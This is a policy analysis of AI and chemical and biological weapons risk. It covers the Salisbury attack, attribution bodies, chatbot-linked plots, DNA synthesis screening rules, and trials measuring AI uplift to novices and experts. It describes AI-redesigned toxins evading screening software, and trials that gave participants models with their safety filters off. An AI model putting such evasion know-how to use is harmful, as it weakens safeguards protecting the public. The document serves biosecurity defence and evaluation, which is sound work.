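In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to them, died that July after coming into contact with the discarded poison.

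Governments first had warning of these chemicals a quarter of a century earlier. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the secret programme that developed them, revealed the programme in 1992, and Russia arrested him. He published a book about it in 2008, and the following year the United States told diplomats to avoid discussing the book, according to a leaked cable. The OPCW's scientific advisers wrote in 2013 that they had too little information to comment. Governments had a respectable reason for silence, since a public list can draw attention to the chemicals on it. But while these chemicals were unlisted, OPCW members had no routine duty to declare them.

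The November 2019 amendment was the first change that members had made to the Schedules, and it took effect in June 2020. An earlier listing would have given inspectors a clearer duty to ask about Novichoks, but it would probably not have prevented the attack, because a government willing to hide a nerve agent would also leave it out of a declaration. The amendment came twenty months after the attack, which is quick for a treaty but slow compared with software that can propose thousands of molecules in a few hours.

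### Skill and organisation as barriers

Aum's members also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but failed. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, compares Aum's programme with the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African ones. She argues that money, equipment and materials explain less about the results than most analysts assume, and that other factors explain more.

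Tacit knowledge passes between people who work side by side, and a programme can lose it when a team breaks up. When Soviet managers set up anthrax production in Kazakhstan, they had written instructions from an existing site, but they still needed experienced staff to transfer to the new plant and years of further work.

The way a weapons programme is organised can also lead to poor results, even when its scientists are good. A secret programme keeps its scientists apart to prevent leaks, but this also prevents them from solving one another's problems. Leaders may promote loyal people over competent ones, and frightened managers hide failures.

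In *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (European Leadership Network, 2024), Nicolò Miotto likewise attributes Aum's biological failure mainly to missing tacit knowledge. He adds that the anthrax it grew was a vaccine strain, harmless to people. Missing knowledge only partly explains this, because the group had also failed to obtain a dangerous strain. An audit should treat the two failures separately, because controls on materials help keep dangerous strains from groups like Aum, while a lack of skill makes it harder for them to turn a strain into a weapon. Miotto's explanation has stronger support in the case of Islamic State, which carried out at least 76 chemical attacks between 2014 and 2017, while it held Mosul and had a specialised weapons team. Few of its members had advanced training, and it never got beyond the less deadly agents.

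The argument that AI may erode these barriers runs as follows:

1. Tacit knowledge has been scarce because a beginner needed an experienced person nearby.
2. A chatbot can answer a beginner's questions at the moment they arise, and an automated laboratory can do some of the handling.
3. Beginners will therefore need experienced people less, and shortage of skill will stop fewer of them.

The second step is the weak one, because someone who does not know what has gone wrong may describe it badly, and a fluent answer may be mistaken. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compares a virus to a fine Swiss watch and doubts that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. He is more concerned about experienced people using AI, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprinted New York Times investigation.

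Miotto cites an Islamic State supporter who made ricin in Germany in 2018 as an example of how chemical and biological weapons are becoming easier to make. Miotto writes that the man had no prior expertise and relied "solely on online tutorials", but this omits his contacts in Tunisia. The man also made only a small quantity of poison, far short of a weapon that could kill many people. The case is better evidence that remote coaching can help a beginner get started.

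AI could affect organisation more than the debate about skill suggests. If software did the work of several specialists, a group could be smaller, with fewer people to manage and fewer who might defect or talk. In the audit's terms, that would weaken detection, though this claim rests only on argument. Software would do little to help a state programme whose managers lie to their superiors. On the FBI's account, neither skill nor organisation was a barrier in the anthrax letters case.

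### Establishing use and assigning blame

Before an attack can be investigated, somebody has to realise that it has taken place. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials thought the likely cause was poor hygiene among restaurant staff. The attack was discovered a year later, when the group split and its leader accused his former aides.

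If a government suspects an attack, several procedures are available, and they differ in whether they can name a culprit.

| Procedure | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, set up in the 1980s | Whether someone used chemical or biological weapons | It has no standing team, and the country concerned has to let investigators in |
| OPCW technical assistance visit | Which chemical was present | It does not name a culprit |
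| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, from 2014 | Whether someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon | It does not name a culprit |
| Joint OPCW–UN investigation in Syria, 2015–2017 | Who was responsible | Russia vetoed its renewal |
| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team, created after a vote in 2018 | Who was responsible for attacks in Syria | It cannot prosecute anyone |
| Security Council inquiry under Article VI of the BWC | Whether a state breached the treaty | A permanent member can veto it |

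Under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance so that a team can be formed when needed. One such team was already in Damascus when the Ghouta attack happened. It confirmed that sarin was used, but its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible. Teams have not yet investigated an alleged biological attack under the mechanism and have only trained to do so.

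OPCW investigators interview witnesses, study munitions and collect samples. They seal the samples and record everyone who handles them. At least two laboratories that have passed the OPCW's tests then analyse the samples separately. Assigning blame requires other evidence, such as flight records or information about who controlled the area. The identification team names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" the accusation, a lower standard than criminal courts use.

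Investigators can succeed at every stage without anyone standing trial, as happened in the Salisbury case. The OPCW confirmed which chemical the attackers had used, and British police identified suspects from camera footage and travel records. Prosecutors charged them, but Russia did not hand them over. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation.

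### False stories and agents that are hard to trace

Russian and Syrian officials gave conflicting explanations of the attacks in Syria, sometimes claiming that rebels had released the gas and sometimes that rebels had staged the scene. After the attack on Douma in April 2018, OPCW investigators took two weeks to reach the site. By the end of the month, Russia had brought residents to The Hague to tell reporters that no chemical attack had occurred.

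The OPCW concluded in 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that chlorine had been used in Douma. Two former inspectors disputed the conclusion, and leaked internal documents gave their objections wide publicity. An OPCW inquiry found that both men had breached confidentiality, but this finding did not answer their technical points. The OPCW's identification team gave a much fuller account in 2023, when it blamed the Syrian air force. The OPCW would have been wiser to publish a detailed reply in 2019, because by 2023 the views of people who distrusted it had had almost four years to harden.

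None of this required AI. Russia could end the joint investigation in 2017 with its veto, without persuading anyone. The false stories had less effect among CWC members, who each had an equal vote, and in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign blame.

The BWC had a similar test in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Security Council to investigate under Article VI. Only China voted with Russia, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The request therefore failed, although most members had not voted against it.

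AI makes it easier to fabricate evidence. A government could produce fake videos, documents and witness statements in many languages, and investigators would have to examine them. The government could also dismiss genuine footage as fake. This would weaken investigations that depend on images from places inspectors can't reach. It would have little effect on a sealed sample with a complete custody record, which is a good reason to get investigators to a site quickly. The case for these effects rests on argument, and AI could also help investigators sort footage and spot copies.

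An agent that AI helped to design might be harder to trace. A laboratory can work out the structure of an unfamiliar chemical, but this may take longer without reference data. A larger problem is that a new chemical would have no known history linking it to a developer. In 2018, the identification of a Novichok agent pointed towards Russia because people knew who had developed these agents. With engineered microbes, AI may help investigators. In a 2020 competition, researchers trained models to match altered DNA with the laboratory that had produced it. Such a match is a lead, not proof, and is possible only for laboratories whose earlier work is in the data. Much of the evidence for attribution in the cases above came from defectors, travel records and cameras, and these sources could still help if the agent were new.

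### Police and court cases involving AI

The clearest reported case from 2025 and 2026 is in India. In November 2025 anti-terrorism police in Gujarat stopped a doctor's car and found pistols and materials linked to ricin. According to a Hindustan Times profile of the doctor, police used his phone records to find two other men and said he had not yet produced the poison. The National Investigation Agency took over in January 2026 and later charged all three with planning a mass poisoning for Islamic State (Hindustan Times, *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*). In August a court refused the doctor bail (Chavda, 2026, *અમદાવાદ*), and the charges remain unproven.

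A lead investigator told the New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information already available online, and Google said it knew too little to comment. The agency's statement about the charges, as the Indian press reported it, does not mention AI. The doctor also allegedly had money, helpers and a handler sending instructions through a messaging service. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that a suspect consulted a chatbot, but not that the chatbot gave him any uplift.

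A case in North Carolina is weaker still. In 2025 police charged a woman with trying to poison her husband and cited ChatGPT queries about several poisons, including ricin, according to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Hindustan Times reported that when the husband later sued OpenAI, the company said it had banned the user and given information to the police. Two better-documented American cases, the 2025 attacks in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, involved explosives. Officials described the use of AI in both, according to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025).

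In other recent plots, people filled roles that a chatbot might have filled. The leader of an extremist group pleaded guilty in New York in November 2025 to soliciting hate crimes and sending instructions for making bombs and ricin (MCAC, *Leader of White Supremacist Group Pleads Guilty to Soliciting Hate Crimes*, 2025). In September 2026, prosecutors charged a 21-year-old in Pennsylvania who had allegedly written online about poisoning food at synagogues. Tips from the public and a monitoring group led the FBI to him, and an informant then contacted him (Tress, *ISIS supporter in Pennsylvania sought to poison synagogue food*). Reports of the case do not mention AI.

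Miotto warns that chatbots could let a lone attacker avoid the middlemen and online groups through which police often find such people. The warning is persuasive because someone who asks a chatbot doesn't have to contact a person who might be an informant. But the company that runs the chatbot can see the conversation, so whether detection gets weaker depends partly on how the company responds.

OpenAI banned users who had asked about biological weapons and poisons but did not tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. American law does not generally require companies to report such users, and OpenAI says it does so when it sees an imminent and credible risk. That test is better suited to immediate threats than to attacks that take months to prepare. However, a duty to report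 every alarming question would also lead to reports on students and novelists.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which working scientists' use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. The company banned the accounts but said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. It did not name the scientists, but it shared its findings with government authorities (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). One user was affiliated with a military research institute. These cases are a company's suspicions and should not be recorded as crimes in an audit, but they are observed examples of an AI developer detecting possible misuse and reporting it to authorities.

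### How far the cases can be trusted as a guide

There are very few cases to learn from. The New York Times counts a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, most of them small. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites an Indian assessment that found more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s, none with mass casualties. That is only partly reassuring, because even if 40 incidents were independent and alike, this record would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of mass casualties as high as about 7 per cent in each.

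The cases are also a skewed sample. Historians know most about groups that attacked, got caught or had a defector. When someone gives up because a supplier questioned them, there is no police file, so this kind of prevention goes unrecorded. Intelligence agencies keep some of their successes secret, and a competent state programme may never be discovered.

Nearly all of this history also predates current AI. Aum's scientists had no chatbots, and Ouagrham-Gormley finished her book before there were any capable of helping them. Her account of why programmes fail is still the best starting point, but analysts now also need to check whether a current AI system could have prevented each failure she describes.

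## Checks on DNA orders, chemical purchases and laboratory services

Someone with a design for a weapon, whether from a textbook or an AI model, usually has to buy materials or hire a laboratory to make it. The seller may be the last outsider who can ask questions. Companies that make DNA to order now have a more developed system of checks than most sellers of chemicals or laboratory services, but in December 2026 using it was still voluntary for most of the world's DNA companies.

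### How a DNA company checks an order

A customer who wants a piece of DNA or RNA sends a company its sequence (the order of its chemical letters), and the company makes the molecule and posts it. Synthesis screening adds four steps:

1. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Specialists call a worrying match a "sequence of concern".
2. Staff check whether the customer and the institution are genuine and have a plausible use for the order.
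3. The company keeps a record of the order, the customer and its decision.
4. If doubts remain, the company refuses the order and reports it to the authorities.

A match in the screening software shows only that the company should find out more, because vaccine developers have good reasons to order pieces of dangerous viruses. Whether the company fills the order then depends on the customer check, which is much less standardised than the software. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues write in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) that the criteria for customer checks "often remain qualitative and open to interpretation".

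Companies began screening DNA orders after a series of scares. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly checking the buyer. That year a US government advisory board recommended focusing on the point where a digital order becomes physical DNA, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The first government guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary.

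Benchtop synthesisers have since made DNA orders harder to check. They make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees each order unless the manufacturer builds a check into the machine.

### Who has to screen

The United States regulates screening through research funding. In April 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework that required researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed its screening rules. The first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. His order was also meant to cover research without federal funding. Such research accounts for an estimated 25 per cent of American work on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

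The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and still covers only people and organisations that take federal money for the life sciences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, sets out the main duties:

- Funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
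- Suppliers must run every order above a short minimum length through a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- Suppliers also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders and retain their records for eight years or more.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
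- An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault.

The biggest improvement since 2024 is that NIST is now supposed to test suppliers' screening tools and send trial orders, instead of relying on suppliers to attest that they screen. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called this real progress but doubted whether NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers newly sold benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports both reactions from an article in *Science*. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, so an auditor working in December 2026 should record much of it as planned but not yet in effect.

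Two bills in Congress would extend the screening duty to the whole American market. The Senate bill, introduced by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Neither bill had passed when NTI wrote about them on 12 November.

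The table shows that little of the world had a binding rule. Its entries for other countries are based on Mehta and Hopkins and on Zakaria and colleagues.

| Place or body | Instrument | Who it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, November 2026 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and the companies that supply them | Phasing in until October 2027 |
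| California | State law, 2022 | Purchases by public universities | In effect |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027, with fines of up to 5 per cent of yearly global revenue |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Suppliers, users and makers of benchtop machines | Voluntary |
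| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Common screening protocol | Member companies | Voluntary |
| International Organization for Standardization | ISO 20688-2, 2024 | Companies that adopt the standard | Voluntary |
| China, India and much of Africa, the Middle East and Latin America | None specific to screening | Nobody | No duty |

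Companies may screen orders even in countries that don't require it. BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two large Chinese suppliers, belong to the industry consortium and attest that they follow its protocol. Foreign companies will also have to meet the new American rules if they want to sell to federally funded American customers.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation, has made the best attempt to count the DNA suppliers that screen orders. It maintains a world map of more than 700 suppliers, only 69 of which (about one in ten) had screening that an outsider could identify. That share understates how much DNA is screened, because some companies may screen without saying so and the largest suppliers handle far more orders than the smallest. Researchers whom IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the companies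 they used, mainly because few of those countries had clear rules.

IBBIS also offers a free screening tool, the Common Mechanism, to companies that cannot afford to build their own. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the tool's purpose and warns that free software will not be enough. Companies have tended to compile their own lists of worrying sequences, so one may fill an order that another would question. Those outside the United States have also had few incentives to improve their screening.

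### Sales of chemicals

Chemical suppliers have worked with lists for much longer than DNA suppliers. Under the CWC, companies in member states generally may not sell Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to the four states outside the treaty, and a buyer there who wants a Schedule 3 chemical needs a certificate stating its intended use. National law governs sales within a country. In Britain, for example, a member of the public needs a licence to buy certain poisons, the seller must check it, and businesses must report suspicious transactions to the authorities. The steps are similar to those for DNA, except that checking the order usually means looking up the chemical's name.

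Many dangerous chemicals also have ordinary uses. The seller of an industrial chemical therefore learns little from seeing it on a list, and has to judge whether the amount ordered suits the buyer's business. Sellers also cannot see what a buyer has ordered from their competitors. A government can combine sellers' reports, but only if companies have to send them and an office has the staff to read them.

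These controls can also lapse. The American programme that required high-risk chemical sites to guard against theft and check their customers lost its legal authority in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it. Companies could keep the checks voluntarily, but inspectors could no longer require them. The lapse probably affected the security of chemical supplies that year more than any chatbot did, but an audit that starts with AI might not cover it.

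AI has more effect on custom synthesis, in which a company makes a particular molecule for a client. Staff can compare the molecule with the Schedules, but a new design is unlikely to match anything there. In a 2022 thought experiment by Urbina and colleagues, drug-design software proposed toxic molecules, but the team did not try to make or buy any of them, so the experiment did not show whether a custom synthesis company would have accepted the work. The same kind of software could help such a company by estimating how toxic an unfamiliar request is likely to be. For now, the claims that AI could weaken or strengthen checks on custom synthesis both rest on argument.

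### Laboratories that work to order

Contract research companies, which carry out experiments for clients, could check the client and the requested experiment, keep a log and report suspicions, as cloud laboratories could. These checks matter more as AI models become able to run experiments. In 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Both companies knew who was behind the work, so the project did not test whether such a laboratory would turn away a client with harmful intentions.

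Laws on dangerous pathogens, chemical weapons and exports apply to these companies as they do to other laboratories. But those laws mostly concern what is in the building or crosses a border, and a remote client may never handle either. Recent American measures aimed at the industry don't fill this gap. They concern ownership and nationality, so an American-owned laboratory that accepted anonymous clients would not breach them. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed to restrict American investment in several kinds of foreign biotechnology, including "laboratory automation or cloud lab infrastructure", according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. Under a separate law, the BIOSECURE Act, the government was due to publish a list of foreign "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December, according to Legal 500's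 *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

Hired laboratories can also weaken DNA screening. A DNA company that supplies a cloud laboratory may verify that the laboratory is legitimate but learn nothing about the client who wants the DNA. Governments could require the laboratory to check its clients to the same standard and to pass on the client's name when an order is flagged. This would be one of the cheaper fixes because there are so few cloud laboratories, but extending it to contract research companies, which are far more numerous, would cost more.

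### The test of screening against AI-designed proteins

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most important test of the screening software used by DNA companies. The test examined whether AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software would no longer recognise them. Software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss a redesigned protein with an unfamiliar sequence, even if the protein keeps the same shape and perhaps the same effect.

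Working entirely on computers, the team used freely available design software to generate thousands of variants of known proteins of concern, and ran their sequences through the screening tools. The tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences, and Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, an interview with the project's leader Eric Horvitz, states that most of the redesigned toxins might have evaded screening. The toolmakers then updated their software. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication.

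The 97 per cent figure applies only to the variants that the researchers thought most likely to work like the original protein. Focusing on these is sensible, since a tool that flagged every distant relative of a toxin would give staff too many false alarms. But a computer also predicted which variants would work, so if those predictions were wrong, the tools could have been catching the wrong ones.

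Horvitz and Wittmann found the weakness in 2023, while preparing an example for a workshop on AI and protein design. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, a White House biosecurity official who attended advised them against distributing the paper. They followed the computer security practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Over ten months they worked discreetly with toolmakers, DNA companies and IBBIS, and they sent out the fix before the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The journal agreed to leave the most sensitive data and methods out of the public version, and IBBIS decides which researchers may see them.

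This was a good way to handle the discovery, because the companies most exposed to the flaw were protected before most people knew about it. It depended on a small group of toolmakers who knew one another. Companies using old screening software did not benefit until they updated it, and companies that do not screen orders did not benefit at all.

Some of the study's co-authors also worked for organisations that make or use the tools. Nobody else could have repaired the software, but their involvement meant that the people reporting the improvement were partly testing their own work. NIST's planned trials would provide a more independent check. The trials would have to be repeated, because a tool that passes against one generation of design software may fail against the next. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting whether a protein unlike any known threat would be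 harmful will be a harder problem.

### From a flagged sequence to a stopped order

The study shows whether a tool flags a sequence. It does not show that the redesigned proteins would have been toxic, since nobody made them, or that a buyer could have turned the DNA into a weapon. It also leaves out the company's staff, who may carelessly fill a flagged order or refuse an unflagged one because the buyer is obviously implausible.

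For a company that investigates customers only after a match, the chance of stopping a dangerous order is roughly

P(stopped) = P(seller screens) × P(software flags the order) × P(staff then refuse it).

Suppose that 80 per cent of sellers screen orders, their software flags 97 per cent of dangerous ones, and staff refuse half of those flagged. The first and last figures are invented. Together, these checks would stop about 39 per cent of dangerous orders (0.80 × 0.97 × 0.50), so a system can perform poorly even with excellent software. Software that flagged every dangerous order would add only about one percentage point. Persuading the remaining sellers to screen, or training staff to refuse more of the dangerous orders flagged, would help much more.

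The formula also shows that the checks on the sequence and the customer, which look separate, are linked. In Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA company executive describes how a supplier investigates the customer and the intended use once a sequence of concern turns up. If the software misses the sequence, that investigation never starts. The 2024 American framework had the same weakness, because its first stage required a check on the customer's legitimacy only for flagged sequences. A basic identity check on every order would make the two checks more independent, and would work equally well whether or not AI had designed the sequence.

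There is also evidence that customer checks perform badly even when the buyer has no help from AI. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory placed orders with 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped material that should have prompted questions. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Like the Wittmann study, this test did not show whether the recipient could have made a working pathogen. But it covered the whole process from order to delivery, so it is better evidence of what companies do in practice.

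AI weakened the sequence check, an effect classed as "tested" in the audit, and the repair restored much of what was lost. The poor performance of customer checks should not be attributed to AI. AI could make these checks less reliable by helping impostors produce convincing websites and paperwork, or more reliable if companies use it to compare customers' claims with public records, but both effects are only "argued".

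### Whether to make screening compulsory

Gammack wants the government to regulate his own industry. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a company that skips it can be cheaper and faster. Such a company is a free-rider, because it benefits from the industry's good reputation without contributing to it. James Diggans, who chairs the industry consortium, is more hopeful. In CEP's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), he says that everyone in the field has "a vested interest" in legitimate use. Both are probably right about the companies they know best. A scandal would badly hurt a large supplier, but a small one that is struggling to survive may care more about short-term sales.

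In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory, as reported in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Their support is politically useful, but DNA companies and their customers, rather than AI developers, would bear the costs. A government could reasonably accept their advice and still ask what the AI developers will do themselves.

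The usual objection to compulsory checks is that they favour large companies. Mehta and Hopkins warn that established suppliers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than newcomers, and could shape the rules to suit themselves. Free tools and public standards reduce this risk. Zakaria and colleagues add that demanding the most advanced methods from the start may drive away suppliers in poorer countries. They propose that these suppliers start with basic sequence checks, simple identity checks and records, and add harder tasks later. This is sensible, provided that this first stage has an end date.

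They also cite studies of Britain and the EU which found that the benefits of screening substantially exceed the costs. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely and how harmful a deliberate epidemic would be, which nobody can estimate well. The finding is therefore best taken as a sign that screening is cheap compared with a disaster. Two of the four authors work for organisations that provide free screening tools.

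Screening also raises a privacy problem, because a drug company's order may reveal what it is developing, and the company may not want an outside screening service to see the sequence. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free service that uses cryptography to check an order without disclosing it, and suggests that such tools could win over governments that have been reluctant to burden their own companies. The service protects the sequence but not the customer's identity, which the DNA supplier still has to record. Under the new American policy, the screening tool also reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Most flagged orders come from legitimate scientists, so the FBI will need a quick way to close innocent cases, or researchers will come to expect ordinary vaccine work to put them on a police file.

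The strongest objection to an American screening law is that a buyer refused by American companies can try a supplier in a country with no rules. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, and proposes adding screening to the American and Chinese governments' talks on AI. Mehta and Hopkins think an American law alone could still plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them.

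That estimate is reasonable for ordinary orders but too high for dangerous ones, because malicious buyers would place more than half of their orders with the half of the market that the law does not cover. Still, a buyer who has to look abroad loses time, may have to get a package through customs and may contact a company that reports the request. A national law would therefore help even before China or India adopted one, though less than the share of the market it covers suggests.

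*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the goals for 2030 of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, while DNA stays cheap and easy for honest customers to buy. It also wants enough secrecy that malicious buyers cannot tell which companies are lax. This secrecy partly conflicts with the other goals. Researchers need to know which suppliers the government has certified, and voters need to know about a policy's failures to judge it. NIST could publish the list of certified companies and its overall test results, and keep each company's results confidential while that company fixes its faults.

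Even a complete system of checks on DNA orders would cover only some weapons. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter an organism without ordering synthetic DNA, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals.

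## Experiments on how much AI helps novices and experts

Governments, companies and laboratories maintain most of the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but the difficulty of making and using these weapons is also a barrier. Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological agents partly because its members lacked tacit knowledge. If AI can replace some of that knowledge, more people may succeed even if laws and inspections stay the same. Researchers have begun to test this, but the main experiments concern biology, so their results may not hold for chemical weapons.

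### How researchers measure uplift

An AI model that scores well on virology questions may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it. To measure how much AI helps, known as uplift, researchers compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. They usually assign participants at random, so the two groups are likely to be similar in ability.

How much AI appears to help depends on what the comparison group can use. If that group had no tools, the measured benefit of AI would include help that a search engine could also have given. Most researchers therefore let the comparison group use the internet, since a real attacker would have it too.

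Uplift can be expressed as a difference or as a ratio:

difference = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

ratio = P(success with AI) ÷ P(success without AI)

If AI raised the success rate from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the rate would have tripled, which sounds alarming, but 97 people in 100 would still fail. Readers need both the ratio and the actual rates, and many headlines give only the ratio.

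Trials also differ in what participants do. Some ask them to write a plan, which is fairly cheap and safe, but someone then has to judge whether the plan would work. Others have them do laboratory work, which costs more and takes longer but shows whether they can do it.

### Trials of written plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the best-known early trial, conducted for the American research organisation RAND. Fifteen teams of three researchers posed as malicious groups and planned a biological attack. Twelve teams worked on four fictional scenarios, three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The other three teams had less relevant expertise and also had a model. Every team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member.

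Eight specialists, half in biology and half in security, scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O). The overall score was the geometric mean, √(B × O), which is lower than the ordinary average when the two scores differ. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would have an ordinary average of 5 but a geometric mean of 3.

The plans written with AI were not significantly more viable than the others, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. The study's design does not support a conclusion that strong, because only four teams worked without a model, and the researchers acknowledged that differences in skill and approach between teams probably mattered much more than access to AI. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, sensibly advised readers to treat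 this and another early study as guides to designing better ones rather than as conclusive.

In the same period, OpenAI ran a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but the effect was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it suggests that people who already know the subject benefit more from using a model.

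Later trials of experts found larger gains. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates earned an average of 64 per cent of the available marks with the company's models and 37 per cent with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

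Some researchers at RAND had also reached a more worrying conclusion by 2025 than their colleagues had the year before. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples of models' answers that current systems can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. The two RAND publications do not necessarily contradict each other, because the models had improved a great deal since 2023. But Brent and McKelvey did not run a trial, so their examples do not show that a novice could recognise a correct answer, as a specialist can, and then carry it out.

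### The laboratory trial of 2025

Few earlier studies tested whether AI helps with physical laboratory work, and those were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

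The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet only. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The AI group could then use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other group, and neither group could ask outsiders for help.

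Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

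The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The team had announced this measure in advance, which prevented them from choosing the most striking result afterwards. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

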